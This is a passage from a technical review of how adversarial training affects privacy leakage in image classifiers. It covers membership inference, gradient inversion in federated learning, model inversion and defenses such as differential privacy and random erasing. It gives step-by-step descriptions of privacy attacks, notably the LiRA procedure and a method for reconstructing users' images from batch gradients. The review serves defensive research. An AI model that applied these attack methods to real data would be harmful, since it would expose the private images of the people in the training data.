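| Yale Face, standard | 98.3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% | 11.7% |
| Yale Face, adversarial training | 96.7% | 99.0% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 37.7% |
| Yale Face, IBP | 85.8% | 94.4% | 69.7% | 76.1% | 52.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 92.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 14.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 90.9% | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IBP | 86.3% | 82.6% | 78.4% | 52.7% | 5.3% |
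| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% | 51.3% |

The largest rise in advantage, about 4.5-fold, is for IBP on Yale Face, and it depends on the attack that uses the provable worst case. With the plain threshold, attack accuracy on the same classifier is only 60.5 percent, an advantage 1.8 times that against the standard classifier. Adversarial training raises the advantage about 3.2-fold on Yale Face, twofold on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5-fold on CIFAR-10. It also roughly doubled the advantage, from 10.7 to 20.3 percent, for a network that recognizes activities such as walking from a smartphone's motion sensors.

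### Why training images stand out

Adversarial training makes predictions stable around the training images, but much of that stability doesn't extend to new ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier withstands the attack on 96.1 percent of training images and 46.6 percent of test images. An attacker could therefore perturb an image and guess "member" whenever the prediction holds. This rule would be right for 96.1 percent of members and 53.4 percent of non-members, or 74.7 percent overall, almost as good as the 75.7 percent in the table. The test is useless on a standard classifier because the perturbation changes the prediction for nearly every image.

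The robust CIFAR-10 classifier leaks almost as much membership information without any perturbation. The plain threshold is right 74.9 percent of the time. Guessing "member" for every correctly classified image would be right only 56.4 percent of the time, because ordinary accuracy is just 12.7 points higher on training images than on test images. Most of the signal must therefore come from how confident the classifier is.

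Song and colleagues also measured how much single images influence a model. They removed ten CIFAR-10 training images, one per class, retrained the classifier and recorded how much its confidence on each removed image changed. They repeated this six times, covering 60 images in total. The robust classifier's confidence depended more on whether an image had been in the training set than the non-robust classifier's did.

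Leakage also rose with the amount of adversarial training. The best attack reached 67.2 percent when half of the CIFAR-10 training images were perturbed, 72.2 percent when three quarters were, and 75.7 percent when all were. With all images perturbed, the best attack's result rose from 66.5 percent at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 72.4 percent at 4/255.

If the leakage occurs because robustness generalizes poorly, better generalization should reduce it. Song and colleagues tested this with a penalty that makes the network's logits for ordinary and perturbed images follow similar distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy on test images from 68.1 to 78.7 percent and cut membership accuracy from 64.5 to 51.5 percent. The resulting classifier was more robust and less exposed to these attacks than the standard one, although its accuracy on ordinary images was about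 five points lower. On Yale Face, the penalty cut membership accuracy from 68.8 to 63.1 percent, still above the standard classifier's 55.9.

### Provable defenses that didn't raise the risk

On Fashion-MNIST, the three provable defenses reduced membership risk, although the paper concludes that all six defenses increase it. The best attack was right between 50.6 and 52.7 percent of the time against these three, compared with 57.1 percent against the standard classifier. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 92.2 percent to between 74.3 and 86.3 percent.

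These classifiers also fitted their training images poorly, with training accuracy below 90 percent. A network that fits its training images poorly is less likely to treat them differently from other images. To check this explanation, Song and colleagues applied one of the provable defenses to a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a network can fit more easily. Membership accuracy rose from 71.5 percent for the standard classifier to 78.5 percent at a budget of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255 it fell to 72.7 percent, and training accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 percent.

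Low membership leakage can therefore mean either that robustness generalizes well or that the model has learned its training data poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, poor learning explains at least part of the provable defenses' low leakage.

### When robust training reduces overfitting

In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Jamie Hayes proved that adversarial training can make membership inference easier or harder, depending on the perturbation budget and the number of training images. Hayes measured risk by the loss gap, the average loss on test images minus the average loss on training images.

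The setting has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each feature has mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, with noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear, its loss is −y(θ · x), and no weight can exceed a fixed size. The product of a feature and the label, averaged over the n training images, is close to μ but varies with the images drawn.

Standard training gives the feature full weight in the direction of this average. The weight changes only if chance pushes the average below zero. With adversarial training, the average has to exceed ε for the feature to survive the attack, so the cutoff moves from zero to ε. If ε is half of μ, the cutoff is closer to where the average usually falls, and the particular training images affect the weight more often. It follows from Hayes's formulas that the robust classifier has the larger loss gap exactly when

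exp(−n(μ − ε)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(μ + ε)²/2σ²) > 2 · exp(−nμ²/2σ²)

When μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, two training images are enough to satisfy the inequality. When ε = 2μ, the inequality fails for every n, so the robust classifier always overfits less. For any fixed ε, both loss gaps approach zero as the training set grows.

The formula for the robust weights wrongly reverses a weight's sign when the feature's average is below ε. A weight of zero would give a lower worst-case loss. Using zero instead changes the size of the robust gap but not the inequality in this comparison.

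A more serious limitation is that the private case at ε = 2μ is not useful. An attacker can use that perturbation budget to turn the average member of one class into the average member of the other, so no classifier could be robust at that budget. Hayes acknowledges that such perturbations can change an input's true class, but argues that smaller budgets can give the same benefit when training data are scarce.

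In tests on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the robust classifiers resisted membership inference better than the standard ones when trained on 200 to 500 images. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both, but it fell faster for the standard classifiers, which ended up leaking less than the robust ones. The robust classifiers' advantage on small training sets may have little practical value, since a few hundred images are too few to train a good CIFAR-10 classifier. Even with 10,000 images, Song and colleagues' small standard network was only 71.8 percent accurate.

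The proof also assumes that one loss threshold suits every image. Hayes found that setting a separate threshold for each image changed overall attack accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how well an attack identifies the most exposed images.

### Stronger membership attacks

A membership inference attack can fully expose some members even if its overall accuracy is close to chance. If it identifies one member in a thousand with no false alarms and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is only 50.05 percent. For this reason, *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of non-members as members.

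By this measure, the older attacks perform very poorly. On a standard CIFAR-100 classifier, a confidence threshold was right 75.6 percent of the time overall but identified only 0.08 percent of members, slightly worse than random guessing. The threshold tends to pick out easy images, on which any classifier would be confident, and miss the unusual images that the model has memorized.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, accounts for how difficult each image is. Li and colleagues ran it as follows.

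1. Train 128 models, each on a random half of 60,000 images, so that 64 models have seen any given image and 64 haven't.
2. Convert each model's score p for the image's correct class to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the results from the models that saw the image and another to the results from those that didn't.
4. Find the target model's score on the same scale, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

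Suppose models give an unusual photograph a score of about 0.2 when they haven't trained on it and 0.95 when they have. A score of 0.9 is then strong evidence that a model trained on the photograph, even though many ordinary photographs score 0.99 without being in the training data. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, LiRA identified 25.7 percent of members.

The table gives LiRA's results for standard training and four kinds of adversarial training. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's weights during training, so that the loss stays low when they change slightly. The accuracy gap is ordinary accuracy on training images minus that on test images.

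| Training | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Accuracy gap | Members identified | CIFAR-100: robust accuracy | Accuracy gap | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 7.2 points | 8.2% | 0% | 29.7 points | 34.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 38.8% | 17.0 points | 23.8% | 16.9% | 48.2 points | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 16.2 points | 17.9% | 19.7% | 49.0 points | 60.2% |
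| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6 points | 10.6% | 23.9% | 30.9 points | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 11.4 points | 12.4% | 23.3% | 44.6 points | 57.5% |

The effect Song and colleagues found persists under the stronger attack. Every adversarially trained model leaks more than the standard one, although for AWP on CIFAR-10 the difference is within the variation between models. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the attack identified 5.3 percent of members for the standard model and between 8.5 and 10.6 percent for the adversarially trained models.

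Among the robust models, however, a more robust model doesn't always leak more. AWP is more robust than Mądry and colleagues' method on both CIFAR datasets, yet LiRA identifies far fewer members of its training set. Within a single training method, though, leakage generally rose as the perturbation budget increased toward 8/255.

Li and colleagues attribute the leakage to memorization, which they define as how much more likely a model is to classify an image correctly if it trained on that image. Adversarial training increased memorization of many images that a standard model hardly memorized. It made little difference to unusual images that the standard model had already memorized.

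They also argue that the accuracy gap explains less of the leakage than researchers had thought. Across data augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, the gap's correlation with leakage was 0.22 under LiRA, compared with 0.71 under an older attack. But across the five training methods in the table, the correlation is 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. Although five points are few, they suggest that overfitting still accounts for much of the difference in leakage between standard and adversarial training.

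More recent figures are similar. In *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024), LiRA identified 20.3 percent of CIFAR-10 members and 67.2 percent of CIFAR-100 members when run on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The paper shares an author with the earlier study and reports no standard model for comparison, so it is stronger evidence for the size of the leakage than for its cause. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how defenses affect unrelated risks, and likewise lists overfitting and memorization as the main drivers of such side effects.

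These percentages may overstate what a real attacker could achieve. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA does much worse when the target isn't overfitted, the attacker has to set the threshold using their own models, and members make up at most a tenth of the candidates. The scarcity of members matters even at the success rates in the table. If 100 of 10,000 candidate images were members, LiRA run against the CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method would correctly identify about 24 members and wrongly flag about 10 nonmembers. Against the standard model, it would identify about 8 members and also wrongly flag about 10 nonmembers.

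The 2026 study also found that models with a higher ratio of test loss to training loss leak more. It is unclear whether this holds when comparing standard models with robust ones, because a standard model's training loss can be close to zero, which makes its ratio very large even if it leaks less than a robust model.

### Gradient inversion in federated learning

In federated learning, users train a shared model without uploading their data. A central server sends each user the current weights. The user computes how the weights should change to lower the loss on a batch of private images, and returns only this gradient.

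Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, consider an attacker who runs or has hacked the server and follows the normal procedure, but tries to reconstruct users' training images. The attacker has the model's weights and the gradient averaged over the batch. If users train adversarially, the gradient comes from perturbed images, but these look almost the same as the originals.

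Earlier attacks searched for a batch of images that would produce the same gradient. This works for one or a few images, but a large batch blends too many contributions together. Zhang, Chen and Li separate the contributions first, using the network's last layer. That layer has one list of weights per class, which it multiplies by the image's features to get the class's logit. For a single image with features r, the gradient for the correct class's weights is

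−(1 − p) · r

where p is the score of the correct class. The gradient for any other class's weights is r multiplied by that class's score. If only one image in the batch belongs to a class, the gradient for that class's weights consists of that image's features plus small contributions from the others.

Adversarial training makes this separation cleaner because the perturbation lowers p. In a batch of two images, a standard model might score the first at 0.99 and the second at 0.01 for the first image's class. The gradient is then proportional to −0.01r₁ + 0.01r₂, an equal mixture of the two images' features. With adversarial examples, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient is then proportional to −0.7r₁ + 0.2r₂, which is mostly the first image's features.

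The attacker can also usually tell which classes are in the batch. Features in these networks are never negative, so only classes in the batch can have negative entries in their gradients. In the final step, feature inversion, the attacker starts from random pixels and takes 5,000 gradient steps to match the recovered features, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. This step relies on Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust features are much easier to turn back into images.

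Zhang, Chen and Li took 5,000 ImageNet photographs, placed each in five random batches and kept the best result for each. With ResNet-18 and batches of 256, they recovered the features of about 3,500 photographs almost perfectly from the adversarially trained network, and fewer than 1,000 from the standard one. The final images from robust networks often showed the object clearly, sometimes with details such as the branches around a bird, while those from standard networks were patterns that revealed little.

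LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with zero meaning no difference. With a robust ResNet-50 and batches of 256, the reconstructed images had an average LPIPS of 0.442, slightly better than the best earlier attack's 0.484 with batches of only eight. The robust model's images are therefore recognizable but not close to exact copies.

The attack also assumes that no two images in a batch share a class. This would almost never be true of 256 random images from 1,000 classes, although Zhang, Chen and Li say it generally is. If the classes are equally common, each image has about a 22 percent chance of sharing its class with another, in which case their features mix. Shared classes would be much more common with CIFAR-10, which has only ten. A user whose photographs mostly show the same few people would be harder to attack for the same reason.

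### Reconstruction quality and the perturbation budget

*Model Robustness Will Hurt Data Privacy?*, a 2021 conference talk by Gao, Tang and Huang, also reconstructed training images from a model's gradient. Their attacker is therefore closer to the malicious server than to someone who has only the finished model, but they give little detail about how the attacker obtains the gradient. They measured quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares pixel errors with the full brightness range and is higher for better reconstructions.

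| Network and dataset | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR | 1.47 | 15.78 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR | 5.02 | 11.72 |
| WideResNet34-10, CIFAR | 0.53 | 13.58 |
| Small network, MNIST | 4.83 | 14.11 |

By the usual formula, a ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a typical error of 84 percent of the brightness range, and a ratio of 15.78 to 16 percent. The image reconstructed from the robust network is therefore rough but recognizable, while the one from the standard network shows almost nothing.

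The advantage shrinks at large budgets. For PreActResNet18, the ratio rose from 14.56 at a budget of 4/255 to 16.43 at 16/255, then fell to 1.28 at 32/255. The MNIST network peaked at 18.53 with a budget of 0.6 and fell to 7.35 at 0.9. This resembles the rise and fall in gradient quality that Srinivas and colleagues observed. However, the MNIST peak can't reflect robustness at the training budget, because no classifier can withstand a budget of 0.5 or more, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray.

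The measurements also seem to vary by several points. Gao and colleagues report 14.11 for the MNIST network in one comparison and 11.04 in another, with the same budget and step size. This difference is too small to cast doubt on the main result for PreActResNet18, but large enough to matter when comparing similar budgets.

### Where overfitting and recognizable gradients predict different things

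Membership inference works only if a model responds differently to its training images than to other images. A class can be inverted if the gradient leads to features that people recognize, and these may also appear in thousands of images outside the training set. Adversarial training can affect both, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when other conditions change.

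One such condition is the amount of training data. More data should reduce membership leakage, as it does in Hayes's model, but it needn't make a class harder to reconstruct. In the 101-pixel example, a classifier trained on unlimited data would reveal nothing about who was in the training set, yet its gradient would still show the visible pixel. Membership can also leak when reconstruction fails. Torp and colleagues found no usable faces in their network trained on shuffled labels, but guessing "member" whenever that network predicts the assigned label would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

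The explanations also lead to different predictions about methods that help robustness generalize. If overfitting causes the leakage, these methods should reduce it, and the membership inference results for AWP and for Song and colleagues' penalty fit that prediction. If recognizable gradients cause it, there is no reason to expect less class inversion from the same models, and there might even be more. Running the Plug-and-Play Attack on face classifiers trained with and without AWP would test this. Stopping adversarial training early would be another test, because it limits overfitting while leaving the model fairly robust. That test would also help interpret Mejia and colleagues' original comparison, in which the robust network had both clearer gradients and a larger accuracy gap.

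Gradient inversion doesn't fit the overfitting explanation. Zhang, Chen and Li took their photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks hadn't memorized them during training. The private information came from the gradient the user had just computed. Recognizable features help with the final reconstruction, but recovering them depends on the model's low confidence in the perturbed images. A network that has overfitted to its adversarial examples would be more confident, which should make feature recovery harder and membership inference easier.

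Results on network size give some indirect support for this. Song and colleagues found that, under adversarial training, larger networks fitted the perturbed training images better and leaked more membership information. Zhang, Chen and Li found features easier to recover from the less accurate architectures, which they suspect were less confident on adversarial examples. Once the attacker had the features, though, the more accurate architectures gave better final images. A change that protects users from one of these attacks could therefore leave them more exposed to another.

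## Tests of methods meant to give both robustness and privacy

Differential privacy sets a provable limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. This guarantee makes it a natural choice to combine with adversarial training, and several research groups have tested the combination. Other methods change the training images or the deployed model's outputs.

### Differential privacy

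A training method A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[ A(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^b · Pr[ A(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

Here b is the privacy budget, with a smaller b meaning more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Papers usually write the privacy budget as ε, the same letter as the perturbation budget.

The formula directly limits membership inference. Let S be the models on which an attack answers "member" for a given photograph, and suppose the attack wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members. With b = 2, it can identify at most e² × 0.1 percent, or 0.74 percent, of members, plus δ. By comparison, LiRA identified 23.8 percent on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. With b = 8, the limit is 298 percent, and a limit above 100 percent does not restrict the attack at that error rate.

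At each weight update, the usual private training method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each image in the batch, and shrinks any gradient longer than a clipping bound C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights. With C = 1, an unusual photograph whose gradient has length 5 gets no more influence than one whose gradient has length 1, and the noise hides much of the influence that remains.

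### Whether private training weakens robustness

Clipping and noise change a classifier enough to affect its robustness, even though they don't target adversarial examples. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST without privacy and with a privacy budget below 5. Private training cut ordinary accuracy from 99.1 to 96.5 percent, and accuracy under a 40-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1 from 80.4 to 60.9 percent. Test images were also about 15 percent closer to the nearest decision boundary in the private network.

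Some private networks appeared to gain robustness instead. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping bound, which also raises the noise, accuracy under strong one-step attacks went up. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, found that gradient masking could explain such gains. On one of their two MNIST networks, with σ = 2 and C = 10, projected gradient descent stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100 percent success rate. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, succeeded 98.3 percent of the time against the private network and 19.1 percent against the ordinary one, with perturbations of total length 1.

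The network that looked robust was therefore among the easiest to fool. Most of its gradients were zero and the rest were very large, so they were of little use to a gradient-based attack. The inversion attacks on NegLS failed for a similar reason.

Mild private training doesn't seem to make networks consistently more or less robust. Boenisch and colleagues tested two network designs with a clipping bound of 1 and σ = 1.3, using an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. For one design, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.37 to fool the private network on every test image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. For the other, the private network was less robust, with a length of 1.06 compared with 1.21.

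### Settings that keep a private model robust

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that the earlier results came from poorly chosen settings. The clipping bound and learning rate don't affect the privacy guarantee, so a trainer can tune both for robustness. Bu and Zhang took a network that others had pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much the learning rate matters.

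| Training of the last layer | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, b = 2 | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private, b = 2 | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Not private | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Not private | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

Both private models have the same privacy guarantee, but one is three times as accurate under attack. A researcher who tunes a private model only for accuracy without an attack would pick the less robust one. After tuning for robustness, the private and non-private models are about equally accurate under attack at this perturbation budget.

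Bu and Zhang also give a theoretical reason why private training might help. They consider two bell-curve classes, one more spread out, and a linear classifier that can adjust only the position of its boundary. In ordinary training, images from the more varied class have larger gradients, which move the boundary to where ordinary accuracy is highest. Tight clipping gives every image equal influence, which can leave the boundary in a more robust position.

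The weights in this model are fixed and equal, so training can't shift the classifier from faint patterns to visible ones. We can therefore learn little from the theory about the features that matter for inversion. One of its theorems is also weaker than it sounds. It shows that a private classifier whose boundary has moved far enough is the most robust linear classifier for some attack size, but that size depends on where the boundary ended up and may not be of practical interest.

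Bu and Zhang then added adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Training of the last layer | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Private, b = 2, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial, not private | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and private, b = 2 | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
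| Adversarial and private, b = 8 | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% |

On these figures, the model with b = 2 comes closest to being both robust and private. Its ordinary accuracy is 3 points lower than the non-private version's, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 13 points lower, but its guarantee against membership inference is meaningful.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the robustness figures. First, they are surprisingly high for a network whose earlier layers never had adversarial training. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained throughout, at 8/255, scored only 53.5 percent under the same attack. Second, Bu and Zhang checked several of their private models (though not the adversarially trained ones) with other attacks, but those attacks all use gradients too. Given Boenisch and colleagues' results, a test without gradients is needed before anyone relies on these numbers.

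The guarantee also covers only what the last layer learned from CIFAR-10. It does not protect the ImageNet photographs that trained the rest of the network. That is fine if those photographs are public, but it means the network never had to learn its features from the private images.

The robustness disappeared when Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a ResNet-18 to decide whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling. Under attack at ε = 2/255, the private models were between 0.5 and 1.3 percent accurate and the non-private model 1.2 percent, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Under an attack that limits the total length of the perturbation, the private model with b = 2 scored 47.0 percent and the non-private one 66.9 percent. That gap of 19.9 points compares with 12 points on unaltered photographs. The test shows that the CIFAR-10 result doesn't automatically carry over. It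 doesn't show that a private face model has to be fragile, because these models had no adversarial training and Bu and Zhang hadn't searched carefully for robust settings.

### Private adversarial training of a whole network

In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) trained whole networks with both methods at once. They used a procedure that Bu, Li and Zhao proposed in 2021. It replaces each image in a batch with one adversarial example, computes the gradients on these examples, then clips the gradients and adds noise as usual.

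The networks had four layers and trained for 200 epochs. The privacy budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The perturbation budgets were 0.25 for MNIST, 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary test images, then accuracy on perturbed images where Thakkar and colleagues report it.

| Dataset | Private only | Adversarial only | Both |
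|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.1 / 94.6% | 94.7 / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% | 85.7 / 76.7% | 72.5 / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 66.0 / 33.7% | 43.1 / 24.4% |

Accuracy falls much more than in Bu and Zhang's experiment. On CIFAR-10 the combined model gets more than half of ordinary images wrong. This is partly because the network is small and reaches only 66.0 percent accuracy with adversarial training alone. Clipping and noise also limit how much a network can learn from each image, and this network had to learn its features from private data.

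Thakkar and colleagues tested privacy with a membership attack that applies a threshold to the model's confidence, much like Song and colleagues' simplest attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 72.2 percent of the time against an undefended network and 77.7 percent after adversarial training. Private training reduced this to 50.2 percent, and combining private and adversarial training reduced it to 50.1 percent, which is no better than guessing. Against the combined model, the attack's accuracy was 50.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 50.4 percent on MNIST, but it did not exceed 54.9 percent against any model on either dataset, so there was little leakage to remove.

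A threshold attack can score close to chance even when a few images are badly exposed, so the formal privacy guarantee matters more than these percentages. The usual proof of that guarantee seems to cover the combined method, although Thakkar and colleagues doubt that the method has a guarantee, because it makes the adversarial examples without adding noise. The proof requires each record to affect an update only through its own clipped gradient. A record's adversarial example depends on that record and on the current weights, which earlier noise already protects, so clipping still limits the record's influence. The argument would fail for a network with batch normalization, which mixes information from different images in a batch. It would also need rechecking if each record contributed several separately clipped examples.

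They also ran the membership attack on each CIFAR-10 class separately, and its accuracy stayed between about 50 and 52 percent. Even when run by class, the attack tests only whether individual images were in the training set, not whether a class leaks. Neither Thakkar and colleagues nor Bu and Zhang ran a model inversion attack.

### One record and one person

The lack of an inversion test matters because differential privacy, as these papers apply it, protects individual photographs, while each class in a face classifier consists of many photographs of one person. FaceScrub has roughly 87 photographs per person, and the usual subset of CelebA has about 30.

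Record-level differential privacy limits how much adding one photograph of a woman to the training data can increase the chance that an attacker can reconstruct a recognizable likeness of her from the model. If the other 86 photographs of her already make this almost certain, the limit does not protect her.

A simple average works the same way. Suppose a pixel value between 0 and 1 records whether a scar is visible, and its average over a person's 87 photographs is 0.9. Replacing one photograph can change the average by at most 1/87, or about 0.011. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, more than four times that change, gives a privacy budget of about 1 with δ at one in 100,000. But an attacker who sees the noisy average will usually get a value between 0.8 and 1.0 and learn that the person has a scar.

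The guarantee extends to groups of records, but it weakens quickly. If δ is zero, a privacy budget of b for one record becomes kb for k records. With b = 1, the factor grows from e, about 2.7, for one photograph to e^30, about ten trillion, for 30 photographs of the same person. The guarantee is then too weak to rule out a leak of the person's face, though the model may not leak it.

A trainer could instead set a small budget for all of a person's photographs together, but a classifier has to depend heavily on a person's data to recognize them reliably, and a small budget prevents that. A model with 530 classes, trained without any of the person's photographs, would name them correctly about 0.2 percent of the time. By the same inequality, a person-level budget of 3 would limit that rate to at most e³ × 0.2 percent, or about 4 percent, plus δ.

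The conflict arises only in models where each class represents one person. If a hospital trains a model to detect a disease and each patient contributes one scan, protecting one record protects one patient, and the class average describes the disease.

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021) introduced MID in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. They explain theoretically why differential privacy does little against inversion, and note that several earlier experiments had found the same. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, nevertheless calls private training the dominant training-time defense against inversion. Private training may offer some protection in practice simply by lowering accuracy, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that protection.

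### Random erasing

MIDRE, from Tran, Nguyen and colleagues' *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024), takes the simpler approach of hiding part of every private photograph during training. Each time a photograph is used, the method fills a randomly placed square with the average ImageNet color. The square covers between 10 percent of the image and a chosen maximum. The rest of training stays the same. Readers can use the published results to check MIDRE's leakage and robustness on the same models.

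Tran and colleagues explain the effect through the network's features. An inversion attack searches for an image whose features match those of the training images. Under MIDRE, the training images are partly erased faces, whose features overlap only partly with those of complete faces. The attack therefore finds features that are slightly wrong for the real person, while the network still recognizes complete photographs. In one high-resolution test, erasing 40 percent of each image cut attack accuracy from 88.7 to 27.8 percent and raised the network's ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points.

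Smith and colleagues trained their own MIDRE models with a maximum of 40 percent and attacked them with the adapted methods that exposed weaknesses in NegLS and Trap-MID. The table compares MIDRE with the undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest Plug-and-Play" is the best result among the original attack and its two adapted versions.

| Measure | Undefended | MIDRE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.3% | 94.1% |
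| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.031 | 0% | 0% |
| Original Plug-and-Play, usual evaluator | 82.3% | 45.6% |
| Strongest Plug-and-Play, usual evaluator | 96.9% | 70.4% |
| Strongest Plug-and-Play, robust evaluator | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Strongest Plug-and-Play, face-embedding distance | 0.712 | 0.815 |
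| IF-GMI, usual evaluator | 97.6% | 77.4% |
| IF-GMI, robust evaluator | 75.4% | 57.4% |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate and almost equally fragile, but MIDRE leaks less on every measure. This counts against the idea that privacy always reduces robustness. Given these accuracies, Smith and colleagues' equation for the strongest attack and the usual evaluator predicts leakage of 85 percent for the undefended model and 84 percent for MIDRE, but the measured gap is more than 26 points.

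MIDRE reduces leakage but still doesn't make the model robust. At the usual budget of 0.031, an attacker can fool either model on every tested photograph. The remaining leakage is also large, since more than half of the reconstructions show the right person even according to the robust evaluator.

The advantage shrinks as the attacks improve. Measured by the usual evaluator, it is 37 points under the original attack, 27 under the strongest Plug-and-Play version and 20 under IF-GMI. Nobody knows how much further it would shrink under stronger attacks. The changes to the attack were generic, and an attack designed around random erasing might do better. Tran and colleagues did test an attack that accounted for the erased regions, but according to Smith and colleagues it wasn't effective.

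DenseNet-169 gives a similar result on FaceScrub, though the match is less close. MIDRE's ordinary accuracy is 92.9 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the undefended model, and its robust accuracy at 0.0025 is 17.7 percent, compared with 24.4 percent. With the smoothed loss and higher learning rate, the usual evaluator recognizes 65.1 percent of MIDRE's reconstructions and 97.8 percent of the undefended model's.

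On CelebA, comparing MIDRE with the undefended model is no longer fair, because MIDRE has lower ordinary accuracy. With ResNet-152, the strongest Plug-and-Play result falls from 69.5 to 25.8 percent, but accuracy falls from 84.5 to 75.6 percent. With DenseNet-169, accuracy falls from 85.6 to 69.6 percent. Two other ResNet-152 models have nearly the same accuracy as MIDRE, so they allow a better comparison.

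| ResNet-152 on CelebA | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | Strongest Plug-and-Play, usual evaluator | Strongest Plug-and-Play, robust evaluator | Face-embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | 74.7% | 6.2% | 52.1% | 53.5% | 0.876 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.01 | 74.8% | 65.8% | 36.4% | 73.4% | 0.887 |
| MIDRE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 25.8% | 29.9% | 0.951 |

Of the three methods, MIDRE leaks the least on all three measures but is also the least robust. Its lower accuracy alone probably doesn't explain its privacy on CelebA. An undefended model stopped early in training, at about 75 percent accuracy, would be a better control, since BiDO and adversarial training have effects of their own.

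Random erasing changes only the images, so a trainer could easily add it to adversarial training. Tran and colleagues say it complements other inversion defenses. Smith and colleagues tested nine privacy methods and two strengths of adversarial training, but always separately. The 2025 and 2026 work discussed here includes no adversarially trained classifier with an added inversion defense, though one may exist elsewhere.

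The combination's effect is hard to predict. Adversarial training makes the gradient follow the face more closely, which might help an attacker reconstruct a complete face from a network trained only on partly erased ones. But the mismatch between complete and partly erased faces might persist, because it comes from the training images and not from noise in the gradient.

### Noise on the answers

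A company that keeps its classifier's weights secret can leave the classifier unchanged and protect only its outputs. Wen, Yiu and Hui (2021) do this in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* by using adversarial examples against the attacker. In the attack they consider, the attacker obtains the scores a service returned for a photograph and feeds them to an inversion network like the one Zhou and colleagues trained.

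The defender trains a similar inversion network as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, the defense works as follows.

1. Compute the classifier's logits for the photograph.
2. Use the stand-in to reconstruct the photograph, and measure the error.
3. Shift the logits in the direction that increases this error.
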